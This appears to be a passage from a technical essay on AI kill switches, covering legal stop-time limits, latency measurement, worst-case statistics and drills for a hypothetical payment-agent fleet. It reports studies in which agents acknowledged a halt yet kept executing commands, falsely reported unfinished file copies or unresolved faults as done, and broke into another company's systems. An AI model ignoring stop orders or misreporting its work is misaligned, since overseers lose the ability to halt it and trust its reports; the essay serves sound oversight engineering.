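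The main argument for a legal limit in seconds is that people can check it. An auditor can compare 35 seconds with a log, but to check "immediately", the auditor must first decide what it means. A supplier might call the 29-second polling design immediate and a regulator might disagree, leaving a court to settle the question long after the incident. Engineers can also design for a number from the start. If the rule said 15 seconds, they would know not to use a cache that lasts for an hour. According to ITPro, Darren Guccione, who heads the security company Keeper Security, expects a mandatory kill switch to shift trust from vendors' claims to controls that customers can verify. Customers would need a definite requirement to verify those controls against.

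A numerical time limit might also reveal how few organisations can stop their agents at all. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60 percent. The survey comes from a vendor, and a loosely worded legal duty might also push these organisations to act. But a company that has never timed a stop can still claim to comply with a duty to stop an agent "immediately", which it could not honestly do if the limit were 15 seconds.

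One argument against a general time limit is that uses vary widely. The payment fleet's deadline can be anything from 6 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on how fast its agents pay. A general limit of 60 seconds would make the slow fleet's owner build a stop twenty times as fast as it needs, yet it would have been too long to prevent the deletion at PocketOS, which reportedly took nine seconds. A News reports that Rand Paul raised a similar worry about breadth when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

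A fast stop can also do more damage than a slow one. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), of a Washington research centre that advises on technology and security, point out that a stop can be as narrow as blocking one network address or as broad as disconnecting a data centre, and that a broader stop may cause more collateral damage. Before choosing, someone has to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. This takes time, and under a short limit a company that has not prepared those answers will use the broadest switch it has, because that switch requires it to know the least.

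The June order to Anthropic fits this pattern in part. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access returned only on 1 July. A one-day limit might have led to the same result. The case shows that a company can target a stop only as narrowly as its tools allow when the order arrives, and a legal time limit gives it no reason to build tools for narrower stops.

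The disruption would reach companies that had nothing to do with the incident. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro that a model's sudden disappearance could overnight disrupt the workflows built on it. Guccione adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. Perhaps for this reason, Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and graduated measures such as slowing a model down, switching off one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. A limit of seconds would suit slowing a model down, but moving a hospital to a backup safely could take hours.

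Speed also conflicts with security. Computer Weekly quotes a critic who warns that if every major AI company had a shutdown button, criminals would try to take control of it, forge orders or extort money with it. The critic also complains that nobody has settled who makes the decision, how quickly they must make it, or what follows if a mistaken stop shuts down an essential service. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) makes the broader claim that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure, and compares them with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the US government. A short legal limit increases the risk from forged orders, because checking an order's authenticity takes time and engineers under pressure to save seconds will be tempted to drop the check. The payment company could let one operator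 stop the fleet alone because a false stop costs it little, but a false stop of a model that thousands of businesses use would cost far more.

A limit in seconds would also depend on the company's cooperation. If a company refused or was unable to stop its system, officials might try to cut the electricity, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could do so quickly within the law. Officials would realistically have to seek a court order, and even that might not stop the system, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If a company was unwilling to stop, the limit would mainly determine the penalty afterwards.

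Machine safety standards avoid much of this dispute by fixing a formula rather than a number. Under ISO 13855, for example, each designer calculates how far a light curtain must stand from the press. A law on AI systems could require each operator to state its harm rate, its tolerable harm and its deadline, to settle the eight decisions in writing, and to pass an audit against its own figures. Prescription software and a payment fleet could then follow the same law with very different numbers.

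The formula has two weaknesses when applied to AI instead of machines. First, an agent's speed has no natural limit, so the law would have to make operators enforce the harm rate they declare, as clause 7 does for the payment fleet. Second, the operator chooses how much harm is tolerable. The payment company has good reason to choose carefully because it loses mostly its own money, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed another company. An operator allowed to decide how much harm to others is tolerable will tend to choose too much, so a regulator would have to set or cap the figure for such harm.

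A fixed number makes the most sense for a narrow task that a few companies perform in similar ways, such as a large model provider cutting off one identified account or job. OpenAI has stated such a figure, 35 seconds, although no independent body has confirmed it. Congress could leave the number to the voluntary shutdown standards in Lieu's bill, or to the federal standards agency, which could revise it as models become faster. A fixed limit is poorly suited to shutting down a whole model, because the safe speed depends on who is using the model that day.

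Lawmakers could also reasonably set the first time limit on detection, as the trading rules did. According to Giella, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks legislators should require monitoring safeguards and not a shutdown mechanism. His reason is that agents cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, which may not stay true. But the recorded delays support putting monitoring first. At OpenAI, eight days passed before an alert, and a limit on stopping time would not have shortened that delay. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80 percent nobody stopped the system at all. An alert rule would need a more precise start event than "the relevant event", such as the first action outside the agent's permissions. A regulator could then check compliance using the same logs that are used to time the stop.

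## Measuring latency and its rare worst cases

The payment company's requirement allows one stop in 1,000 to take longer than 15 seconds and none to take longer than 25. To check whether it meets this requirement, the company has to time its stops correctly, including the ones that go wrong, and then estimate from a limited sample how often the rare late stops occur.

### Where to put the clocks

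Under the requirement, latency runs from when the console logs the press of the stop button to the last payment in the bank's records. Time stamps at the control server, the workers and the payment server help engineers find the slow step, but the measurement cannot end at any of them because the harm occurs at the bank.

An agent's own report is the worst choice of endpoint for measuring latency. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* reports 20 runs in which two older OpenAI models received a halt as a message mid-task. The models acknowledged the halt in every run but never stopped, and they carried out about 2.5 more commands on average. Measuring latency up to the acknowledgement would have recorded all 20 runs as successful stops.

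Agents can also wrongly report a task as complete after checking its status. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), agents built on seven models had to copy a file to another storage site within 30 seconds, while a separate program watched the site. In 56 trials without an artificial fault, 23 copies missed the deadline, and the agents reported 21 of those as complete. In 20 of those 21 cases, the agent had first looked at some status information. Five times, the agent mistook the successful submission of the transfer job for the arrival of the file, although the target still held zero bytes.

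A control service's measurement of its own delay can be precise and still leave out most of the time a stop takes. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes a layer that checks each action an agent proposes before it runs, and reports a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 21.7. The measurement runs from the arrival of the proposed action to the writing of a log entry. This is a fair measure of the time checking takes, but a vendor who quoted such a figure as a stop time would leave out delays in the network, the workers and the bank.

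The system also has to stay in the safe state. In a test described in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process broke a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after a test write had succeeded between two breaks. The payment fleet can look stopped in a similar way. If one of the 200 agents is still running, the bank's record shows no activity for the 10 seconds between its payments. The company should therefore watch the record for perhaps ten minutes after each stop and count the stop as complete at the last payment. It also has to check that the agents had invoices to pay, because an idle fleet looks the same as a stopped one.

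### When two clocks disagree

The console's clock times the start of a stop and the bank's clock times the end. If the bank's clock runs 2 seconds behind the console's, a stop that took 16 seconds appears to have taken 14 and passes. Averaging over many stops does not remove this, because the error is about the same each time.

Engineers avoid the problem where they can by using only one clock. In the tests in *Size-aware Sharding For Improving Tail Latencies in In-memory Key-value Stores* (2018), each request carries its sender's time stamp, and the server copies the stamp into its reply. When the reply arrives, the sender subtracts the stamp from the time on its own clock. The company can time the hold at the payment server the same way. The result is slightly too long because it includes the reply's travel time, but overestimating the latency is safer than underestimating it.

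To use the bank's records, the company has to estimate the difference between the two clocks. Suppose the console sends the bank a query at 12:00:00.0 and receives the answer at 12:00:00.4, with a bank timestamp of 11:59:58.1. The bank stamped the answer during those 0.4 seconds, so its clock is between 1.9 and 2.3 seconds behind. The company can then add 2.3 seconds to every measured stop and repeat the query often, because clocks drift.

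Computers also correct their clocks from time to time, and a correction during a stop can make the measured time too short or even negative. Engineers therefore time intervals on a single machine with a monotonic clock, which only counts forward. Its readings can't be compared with another machine's, so it cannot replace the comparison with the bank.

### Stops that never finish

Suppose the company makes 20 trial stops. Eighteen finish within 12 seconds. In each of the other two, one worker never reacts, and the staff cut its connection after ten minutes. A list of completed stops would have 18 entries, all on time, and would omit the one stop in ten that failed.

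The company should enter the two failures as "more than 600 seconds" and count them as late. It can no longer calculate an exact average, but it can still find the median and the share of late stops, which do not depend on how late the two were. Software often misses such cases because it writes a log entry only when a stop completes. If it opens the entry when the operator gives the order, a stop that never completes leaves a visible blank in the log.

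Lost packets are among the main things to find out about when testing a stop order, though leaving out such bad cases may be reasonable elsewhere. *Size-aware Sharding* gives results only for tests in which the network lost no packets, because its test program did not resend lost ones. That is a sensible way to compare fast data stores.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a stop was on time, for instance because the bank's records were unavailable. Orzechowski and colleagues record such cases as "NotDetermined" and never count a failed reading as a success. A copy that arrives after the deadline stays a miss in their records. For its requirement, the company should count an undetermined stop as late. An overload may be what made the records unavailable, so repeating the trial would tend to replace stops made during an overload with stops made on a quiet network.

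### The test tool that waits for an answer

Full stops interrupt the business, so the company also sends harmless test orders from the console to the payment server, which logs and answers them without holding any payments. The tool that sends these orders should send one every second. Many such tools wait for each answer before sending the next order, which can hide the worst delays.

Suppose a test runs for 1,000 seconds. An order normally takes 0.1 seconds, but halfway through, the control server freezes for 50 seconds and then delivers every queued order. An order due at the start of the freeze takes 50 seconds, one due a second later takes 49, and so on. The waiting tool sends only the first of these orders and never sends the other 49, because it is waiting for the first to finish.

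| | Tool that waits | Tool that keeps to its schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Test orders sent | 951 | 1,000 |
| Orders that took more than 10 s | 1 (0.1%) | 40 (4%) |
| Average | 0.15 s | 1.4 s |
| 99th percentile | 0.1 s | 40 s |
| Slowest | 50 s | 50 s |

If an operator had needed to stop the fleet at a random moment in those 1,000 seconds, the order would have had a 4 percent chance of exceeding the 10-second delivery allowance, but the waiting tool's results imply about 0.1 percent. Gil Tene, a co-founder of the software company Azul Systems, named this error coordinated omission, because the tool unintentionally coordinates with the server and omits the bad measurements. High Scalability's *Your Load Generator is Probably Lying to You*, a summary of a talk by Tene, describes a worse variant, in which some tools send all the orders they missed after the freeze and time each from when it was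 actually sent. Here that would add 49 fast results, and the company would find one late order in 1,000, exactly the share it allows.

The remedy is to send each order on schedule or, where the tool can't, to measure latency from the time the order was due. ScyllaDB's *On Coordinated Omission* (2021) tested a database that could not keep up with the planned load. The 99th-percentile read latency was 647 microseconds by the usual method and 665,087 microseconds from the due time, about a thousand times as long. The maximum is also a useful check. Tene calls it the one number that nobody should ever drop, and it is the only figure in the table that the waiting tool gets right.

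A test can sometimes reasonably wait for each answer before sending the next request. *LLMRunner* (2026), a test program for servers that run language models, imitates users who read a reply before writing their next message, and such users send less when the server is slow. Emergencies can happen while the server is slow, so tests of a stop need to send requests on a fixed schedule. Brooker (2023) notes that the wrong choice of method can make the slowest cases look faster or slower than they are.

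Staff can introduce the same error by postponing trial stops whenever the servers are busy or a supplier has an outage, because the records then contain only stops made in good conditions. Choosing the trial times at random in advance helps, as does logging every postponed trial and the reason for it.

### How many clean trials the requirement needs

Once the measurements are sound, the company has to decide what a run of successes proves. Suppose n independent trials produce no late stop. If the true share of late stops is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the share at which that chance falls to 5 percent and call it the 95 percent upper bound:

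p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the shortcut to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Clean trials | Late share could still be as high as | Time needed at one fleet-wide drill a day |
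|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 days |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 month |
| 120 | 2.5% | 4 months |
| 299 | 1% | 10 months |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 8.2 years |

A company that has stopped its fleet ten times without trouble therefore can't rule out that one stop in four is late. Similarly, Khan notes that a fault that occurs 3 percent of the time has a 4.8 percent chance of not appearing in 100 trials. Published bounds can differ a little from the table because statisticians use several formulas. For example, Orzechowski and colleagues found no errors among 109 copies that their program had accepted as complete. Their upper bound is 3.4 percent, while 3 ÷ n gives 2.8 percent.

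The eight-year figure assumes that no stop is late. If one is, the company needs about 4,740 trials, or 13 years, to support the same claim. Showing 99.9 percent separately for each of the four conditions in its requirement would take almost 33 years, even with no late stops. Trials count towards one total only if the system stays the same, so a company that updates its agents every week can combine at most seven daily drills, unless it can argue that the updates did not affect the stop.

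Littlewood and Strigini (1993) described this difficulty in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluding that nobody can confirm numerically that software meets extremely high reliability requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also notes that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. Daily drills cannot confirm even a target of one late stop in 1,000, which is modest by the standards of aircraft or reactors.

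### Why 200 agents are not 200 trials

Each drill stops 200 agents, so 15 drills over about two weeks yield 3,000 timings. These don't meet the company's target of 2,995 independent timings, because they test the fleet in only 15 situations. All 200 timings in a drill depend on the same control server, network and operator. For example, the length of the control server's queue that morning can determine whether all 200 agents are late or none are.

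Counting each agent's stop as a separate timing would not shorten the testing, even if the agents' delays were completely independent. For a fleet-wide stop to be late only once in 1,000 times, each agent can be late only about once in 200,000 times (see the earlier section on jitter). Showing that takes 3 × 200,000 = 600,000 timings with none late. At 200 timings per drill, the company would need 3,000 drills, which would again take eight years.

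Repeating the stop quickly has a similar limit. Engineers could stop the fleet once a minute on a copy of the system and finish 2,995 trials in 50 hours. That would reveal a fault that occurs at random once in a few hundred stops. It would reveal little about congestion that comes once a month and lasts an afternoon, because the congestion would either fall outside the 50 hours or affect hundreds of trials in a row.

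Conditions can also change during a test. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long language models took to handle an operator's commands to a robot. In one run, the median rose from 17.6 seconds for early commands to 85.0 seconds for late ones, because the model had to reread a longer conversation each time. Trials that used only freshly started agents would not have shown this increase.

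*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to discard the first measurements in a series or analyse them separately, because connections are not yet open and caches are still empty. A real emergency stop usually comes after weeks without one, so it happens under those same conditions. The company should therefore keep the timings of first stops and be wary of the faster repeats, which may understate the delay in a real emergency.

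### Extrapolating from the slowest stops

A pass-or-fail count ignores how close each stop came to the limit. Three hundred stops that all took about 5 seconds are more reassuring than 300 that took up to 14, yet both sets give the same bound of 1 percent. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data, uses this extra information. In a common version, the analyst chooses a threshold and fits a curve to the stops that exceed it:

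share of stops slower than x = q × (1 + ξ × (x − u) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

- u is the threshold and q is the share of stops above it.
- σ, the scale, describes how far those stops typically exceed the threshold.
- ξ, the shape, describes how quickly very slow stops become rarer. If it is zero, the formula becomes q × e^(−(x − u)/σ). If it is negative, there is a longest possible time.

Suppose the company has made 300 trial stops and 30 of them took more than 8 seconds, so u is 8 and q is 0.1, and suppose σ is 1 second. If ξ is 0, about one stop in 11,000 exceeds 15 seconds, and the fleet easily meets its requirement after less than a year of daily drills. If ξ is 0.3, about one stop in 430 exceeds 15 seconds, and the fleet fails. If ξ is −0.3, no stop takes longer than 11.3 seconds. With only 30 slow stops, the estimate of ξ is uncertain by roughly 0.35 in either direction, so the company can't tell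 from these data which of the three cases applies.

*Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) reports research on small embedded processors in which running times could follow any of the three types of curve, so choosing one in advance could produce unsafe estimates. The choice of threshold also matters. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, consider extreme value theory highly reliable when its conditions hold, but note that there is no definitive rule for choosing the threshold.

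Those conditions are that the trials are independent and that they all come from the same unchanging process. Running times of programs often violate them, according to *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020). Stops also violate them because very late stops tend to have different causes from slightly late ones. For example, the waits after lost packets come in steps of 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If no trial lost four packets in a row, the curve is fitted without any data on the 15-second wait. Similarly, the possibility of a cut cable can't be inferred from a set of stops that took between 8 and 11 seconds. The method is more useful for one component that works under steady conditions and yields thousands of timings, such as the control server handling test orders.

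Toba and colleagues prefer a cruder tool that needs no threshold. Markov's inequality states that the share of times above a value cannot exceed the average divided by that value, however the times are distributed. If stops average 6 seconds, at most 6 ÷ 15 = 40 percent can exceed 15 seconds. Applying the inequality to squared times lowers this limit to about 18 percent if the standard deviation, a measure of scatter, is 2 seconds. Higher powers lower it further, but then a few extreme values dominate the result. For one program in Autoware, a software system for self-driving cars, an earlier method based on such powers estimated that one run in 1,000 would take longer than about twice the slowest run observed. Toba and colleagues get closer estimates by using functions that level off, so that outliers count for less. But the average still comes from the trials, so these bounds can't account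 for a kind of delay that never occurred in them.

### Adding up the longest time for each hop

Worst-case analysis starts from the design instead. Engineers determine the longest time each hop can take and add these times, as earlier sections did to get 29 seconds for polling workers, 6 for a check at the payment server and 10.6 for a lease. The total can account for events that nobody has seen yet. Only this method can support the company's second limit, because no number of trials can show that a stop will never take longer than 25 seconds.

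The sum is reliable only if every figure in it is a real limit. The lease length is a real limit because software enforces it. The 3 seconds for a payment already under way include 1 second to prepare and submit it and 2 seconds at the bank, but the 2 seconds are only what the company has observed so far, and the bank could take 20 seconds tomorrow. A sum is also unreliable if it omits a hop, such as a second bank account that the agents can use.

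A program can take too long even when the amount of work it does is limited. Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, studies the part of Autoware that finds a car's position by matching laser scans to a map. A new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds. Takano's version of the program makes at most 31 passes over 2,000 points and compares each point with at most 64 map cells, for a maximum of 3,968,000 comparisons. On inputs designed to be difficult, this version still took up to 610.5 milliseconds, and the original version took up to 988.2. The limit caps the number of steps, but the time per step depends on the memory, the processor and the operating system. Similarly, a payment tool limited to three retries can run indefinitely if each attempt has no time limit.

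The analysis can also be too pessimistic. It assumes that every hop takes its longest time in the same stop, but Takano notes that the separate maxima in a program may not be able to occur together. A company that relied on the sum alone might reject a design that would never be late in practice. The limits are also hard to find. Toba and colleagues describe the traditional method, deriving the longest running time from the program itself, as extremely difficult on modern multi-core processors.

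### What trials still have to show

A structural bound such as the lease changes what the trials have to show. With a pushed stop order, they have to show that at least 999 orders in 1,000 get through in time. With a lease, the workers stop when it expires even if the order never reaches them, so the trials have to show that the expiry works and that the remaining terms of the sum are right.

The expiry is easy to test. Engineers deliberately cut off the renewals and check that the payments end, once for each kind of fault and again after each software change. If a mechanism follows the same steps every time, a mistake will usually show up in the first few attempts. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* describes one such mechanism, a program outside the agent that ends the agent's run when a stop marker appears. It worked in 120 of 120 trials. Those trials alone can't rule out a failure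 rate as high as 2.5 percent, but the paper describes the result as true "by construction", and the trials mainly confirm that the construction is sound.

The company can check the other terms without stopping anything. It can send a test order every second to measure how long an order takes from the console to the control server. This hop became 17.5 seconds slower during the traffic surge, which made the stop late under the lease design. The ordinary logs of the workers and the bank are enough to check the settling time. The other terms of the lease use 7.6 of the 15 seconds, so payments already under way have 7.4 seconds to clear. For any second in the logs, the company can check whether a lease that ran out then would have left a payment open for more than 7.4 seconds.

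Each method gives 86,400 checks a day, or one per second. These checks are far from independent, because one slow minute at the bank affects about 60 of them. But over a year they cover every month-end, holiday and outage, most of which 365 drills would miss.

Complete stops are still necessary because only they test all the hops together. A single late stop matters far more under the lease than under a purely statistical claim, where the requirement allows one stop in 1,000 to take 20 seconds. Under the lease, no stop can take longer than 10.6 seconds if the analysis is right. A single drill that takes 12 seconds therefore proves that one of the terms in the sum is too small or that a hop is missing, and the company can't rely on the sum again until it has found out which.

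## Routine tests and audits

Operators rarely use an emergency stop, so a fault in it can stay hidden until an emergency. Suppose an administrator cleaning up the payment company's user accounts accidentally removes the on-call operators' permission to stop the fleet. Payments continue and the monitoring screens show no problem. Without a test, the company may not discover the fault until an operator tries to stop the fleet and the console rejects the command. Testing the stop more often shortens the time such a fault can stay hidden.

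### How often to test

IEC 61508 uses a simple approximation for safety equipment that can fail silently between tests:

average share of time the stop is broken = λ × T ÷ 2

λ is the number of silent faults a year and T is the test interval in years. A fault that occurs at a random moment between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With one fault a year, the stop is therefore broken for half an interval each year.

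| Test interval | Share of time broken, at one silent fault a year |
|---|---|
| Quarterly | 12% |
| Monthly | 4% |
| Weekly | 1% |
| Daily | 0.14% |
| Hourly | 0.006% |

This share is also the chance that the stop fails in an emergency that comes at a random time. With quarterly tests, the stop would fail in roughly one emergency in eight. The payment company allows only one late stop in 1,000, so the interval between tests can be at most 2 × 0.001 ÷ 1 = 0.002 years, or 17.5 hours. It should be shorter still, because congestion and other causes also make some stops late.

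The formula assumes that staff repair the stop as soon as a test fails. If a test fails on Friday evening and the repair takes until Monday evening, the fleet runs for three days without a working stop, which adds 0.8 percentage points at one fault a year. The company should hold the fleet until the repair is done, or at least confirm that a backup stop works.

The formula also assumes that faults arise at random times, but many arrive with a software release. If the company releases on Tuesdays and tests on Mondays, a fault from a release stays hidden for six days, while the formula assumes an average of three and a half days for weekly tests. A test right after each release would find the fault within minutes.

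Finally, the formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Stopping the whole fleet every few hours would be too disruptive, so the company needs to run partial tests often and complete tests less often. Suppose hourly partial tests find 90 percent of faults and only a complete stop reveals the rest. With quarterly complete stops, the stop mechanism is broken 1.3 percent of the time, almost entirely because of faults the partial tests miss. With weekly complete stops, that falls to 0.1 percent.

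A backup path helps only if the company tests it separately. Under the requirement, if the main stop fails, the console uses a separate line to cut the payment server's connection to the bank. A drill in which the main stop works never uses that line. If each path develops one silent fault a year, the faults are independent, and the company tests both paths weekly, both are broken at once about 0.012 percent of the time. This is (λ × T)² ÷ 3, where λ is the number of faults per year and T is the time between tests in years. If one fault in ten breaks both paths, perhaps because both use the same login, the company has no working stop about 0.1 percent of the time from those shared faults alone.

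### Automatic probes

The most frequent test is the harmless order that the console already sends to the payment server every second. The company can set an alarm for three unanswered orders in a row or for any answer that takes longer than 5 seconds.

These probes quickly reveal a dead link, an expired certificate or a long queue. They would miss the administrator's mistake if they used their own account, because that account would still have its permissions. The company can catch such a mistake by having the console check daily that each person on call has permission to stop the fleet.

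A reply to a test order shows that the order arrived, but the payment server may reply before the order reaches the code that blocks payments. The test would then miss a fault in that code, so the company also needs to issue real stop orders on a small scale. One of the 200 agents could do nothing but send one cent every ten seconds to an account the company owns, and the console could stop and restart that agent every hour. Chemical plants similarly move an emergency valve part of the way to check that it isn't stuck, without shutting down the process. Stopping one agent doesn't show whether the other 199 would stop.

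Probes carry a small risk that a bug will make the fleet halt on a test order or ignore a real one. Ignoring a real order is worse, so the payment server should treat any order without a valid test marker as real. One probe a second adds a negligible load, about 1 percent of the control server's capacity.

### Tests before release

Before each release, engineers can test the stop under deliberate faults. They use a mirrored fleet, which copies the original's software and server sizes and has 200 agents and a simulated bank. They delay every message by half a second, drop 2 percent of packets, freeze the control server for 50 seconds or switch off a server, one fault at a time. During each fault, they issue a stop and time it.

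AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, part of the company's guidance for building agents, recommends a similar routine. Engineers should inject faults at least monthly, and write down beforehand which fallback should activate, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. A release that does not meet these criteria should not go out. The guidance warns that tests without such criteria produce only "an interesting demo", and that engineers should not test components in isolation without also testing a failure of the whole workflow.

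A mirrored fleet is good for finding mistakes in the program, such as a timeout longer than the deadline or a stop order stuck behind status reports. It can't show how the real bank behaves under bad conditions, or whether the live system still has the settings that engineers copied months ago. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports a similar point about critical infrastructure from Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He said that short, isolated tests can make operators think everything works, and that they can't know until they test the whole system.

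A test can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A mirrored fleet with the real bank's credentials could pay money to the wrong accounts, so it should have neither those credentials nor a network route to the bank. Each injected fault should expire automatically, in case the program that created it crashes. Tests in which an agent tries to defeat the stop need the strictest isolation, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

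### An overload test for the payment fleet

Overload deserves its own test because the fault that makes a stop necessary can also slow the stop order. Each trial on the mirrored fleet has five steps:

1. The 200 agents pay ordinary invoices for five minutes while the control server receives its usual 50 requests a second. The simulated bank takes 2 seconds for each payment and keeps its own records.
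2. The agents switch to wrong accounts. At the same moment, a load generator raises the control server's traffic to 150 requests a second and sends on schedule without waiting for answers.
3. After 35 seconds, the time the budget allows for detection and decision, an operator presses the stop button on the ordinary console.
4. The overload continues for ten minutes while engineers watch the simulated bank's records.
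5. The traffic returns to normal, two people release the queue with the agents paused, and engineers compare the payments with the invoices.

Engineers run ten trials this way and ten more in which they send the stop order five minutes into the overload. By then, 15,000 requests are waiting, and a stop order in the ordinary queue would be delayed by 150 seconds. A stop order with priority would take about the same time as in the shorter trials. The 20 trials take about ten hours, so they can run overnight.

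| What engineers check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the button press to the last cleared payment | 15 seconds or less in every trial | More than 15 seconds in any trial |
| Effect of a longer overload | The longer trials take at most 2 seconds more on average | They take over 2 seconds more |
| Payments after the stop | None for ten minutes | One or more |
| Payments before the stop | Never above 20 a second or $500 each | Any breach of either cap |
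| Console display | Shows "held" only after the payment server has confirmed the hold | Shows it earlier |
| After the release | The bank receives every queued payment once | Any payment missing or duplicated |

Failing the fleet for a single late stop is stricter than the requirement, which allows one in 1,000. But a fleet that met the requirement would have only a 2 percent chance of a late stop in 20 trials, so a late stop very probably indicates a real problem. Twenty trials without a late stop do not prove that the fleet meets the requirement, for the reasons in the previous section. The test is mainly useful for catching designs that stop late every time under overload.

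A trial is void if the load generator sent fewer than 150 requests a second, or if payments had already stopped when the operator pressed the button. Payments are likely to stop early if the payment server's own queries wait in the overloaded queue. After its timeout, the server holds payments by itself, so the fleet appears to stop instantly. This protects the money, but the trial then fails to time the stop order. It also means that a surge in requests could halt the company's payments when nothing is wrong. Engineers should record the void trial, give the payment server's queries priority too, and repeat the trial.

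### Full stop drills

In a full drill, the company stops the live fleet with a real order. Staff choose the time at random in advance and warn the bank. An operator presses the button, engineers watch the bank's records for ten minutes, and two people release the payments, starting with one agent. Only a live drill tests the real console, network, credentials and bank together.

A ten-minute hold delays 12,000 payments worth $6 million. The first drill would also expose a conflict in the company's rules. The payment server may forward at most 20 payments a second, and the agents produce 20 a second, so the backlog would never shrink. The company can clear it by pausing the agents for ten minutes after the hold ends. A daily drill would then take up 0.7 percent of the fleet's working time.

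A company that already pauses its agents each night for maintenance can use the emergency stop to start the pause. This tests the stop daily with almost no extra work, but always at a quiet hour, so some drills still need to take place when the servers are busy.

A live drill can go wrong if the release fails and invoices miss their due dates, or if a real fault begins during the drill and staff take its alarms for part of the exercise. Staff need an agreed phrase that means "this is real". For agents whose absence could hurt someone, such as those that answer emergency calls, the company should stop a few at a time and have people ready to take over.

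Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence systems, recommends that operators also practise keeping essential functions going without the AI, so that dependence on it never makes a stop impractical. In the payment company, staff could spend part of a drill paying the most urgent invoices by hand, because an operator who has never seen this done successfully has a reason to hesitate before stopping the AI.

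### Unannounced drills

An unannounced drill measures how long people take to respond to an alarm and order a stop. A small team, which includes one director and a contact at the bank, prepares a realistic fault for a day the operator doesn't know about. The monitor raises its alarm amid the other alerts and complaints that a real fault would cause. The team records the time from the alarm to the stop order, and from the stop order to the last payment. The drill uses the live console, but the wrong payments go to accounts the company owns.

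The drill can reveal that the operator's password has expired, that the alarm goes to someone on leave, or that the operator still asks a supervisor first. It also shows how long the operator takes to decide while other alarms are going off. It can't show how the operator would react to a fault the team hasn't imagined. After a few drills, staff may recognise the signs of one, and if those signs always mean a drill, they may respond less urgently to a real alarm. The operator may also do something the team did not foresee, such as calling the police, so someone on the team has to watch and be ready to end the drill.

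Exercises often leave out the people who would have to respond to a real incident. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) describes a survey of industrial companies by SANS, a security training organisation. Security chiefs required the company's IT security staff in 83 percent of their tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an incident, but plant managers and front-line staff in only 58 percent. Every security chief who answered said their plants would keep running through a complete failure of their office computer systems. But of the 696 practitioners surveyed, only 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent did not know.

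Only 14 percent of the chiefs reported routine technical testing. SANS cautions that the gap between the chiefs' and practitioners' answers is only a rough indication, because it surveyed fewer chiefs and the two groups answered somewhat different questions. Of all respondents, 68 percent said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay a response or create severe operational risk. The payment company should therefore hold some drills while its most experienced engineer is away.

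### Which changes call for a new test

Eurasia Review proposes that a new model, an added tool, an expanded permission or a change in which agents may delegate work should trigger a new assessment before the agents gain more authority. The payment company also lists changes to its network and staff, because these can slow a stop too.

| Change | How it can affect the stop | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
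| New or faster model | Agents may do more harm before they stop | Deadline calculation, overload test |
| New tool or permission | Harm may bypass the payment server | Full drill that also checks the new tool's records |
| Agents may start other agents | The order may miss some of them | Full drill with the extra agents running |
| New software, settings or credentials on the control path | A link may break or a cache may last longer | Overload test before release, probes straight after |
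| More agents or larger payments | The deadline becomes shorter | Deadline calculation, full drill at the new size |
| New operators, rota or login system | Someone may lack the permission or the practice | Permission check, unannounced drill |
| New procedures at the bank | Payments under way may take longer to clear | Settling times from the bank's records |

The company's model supplier may update the model, or the bank may alter its systems, without notice. The company therefore needs to run tests at fixed intervals, even if its own software hasn't changed.

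### How reactors and presses are timed

In a nuclear plant, the reactor protection system drops control rods into the core when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. The NRC's standard technical specifications for Westinghouse reactors define the system's response time as the time from when the measurement passes the limit at the sensor until the coils that hold the rods lose voltage. Plants traditionally verify this time on one redundant channel per refuelling cycle, every 18 to 24 months, so a plant with four channels tests each one every six to eight years. Whenever staff have removed the reactor vessel's head, they also time the fall of each rod before restarting the reactor.

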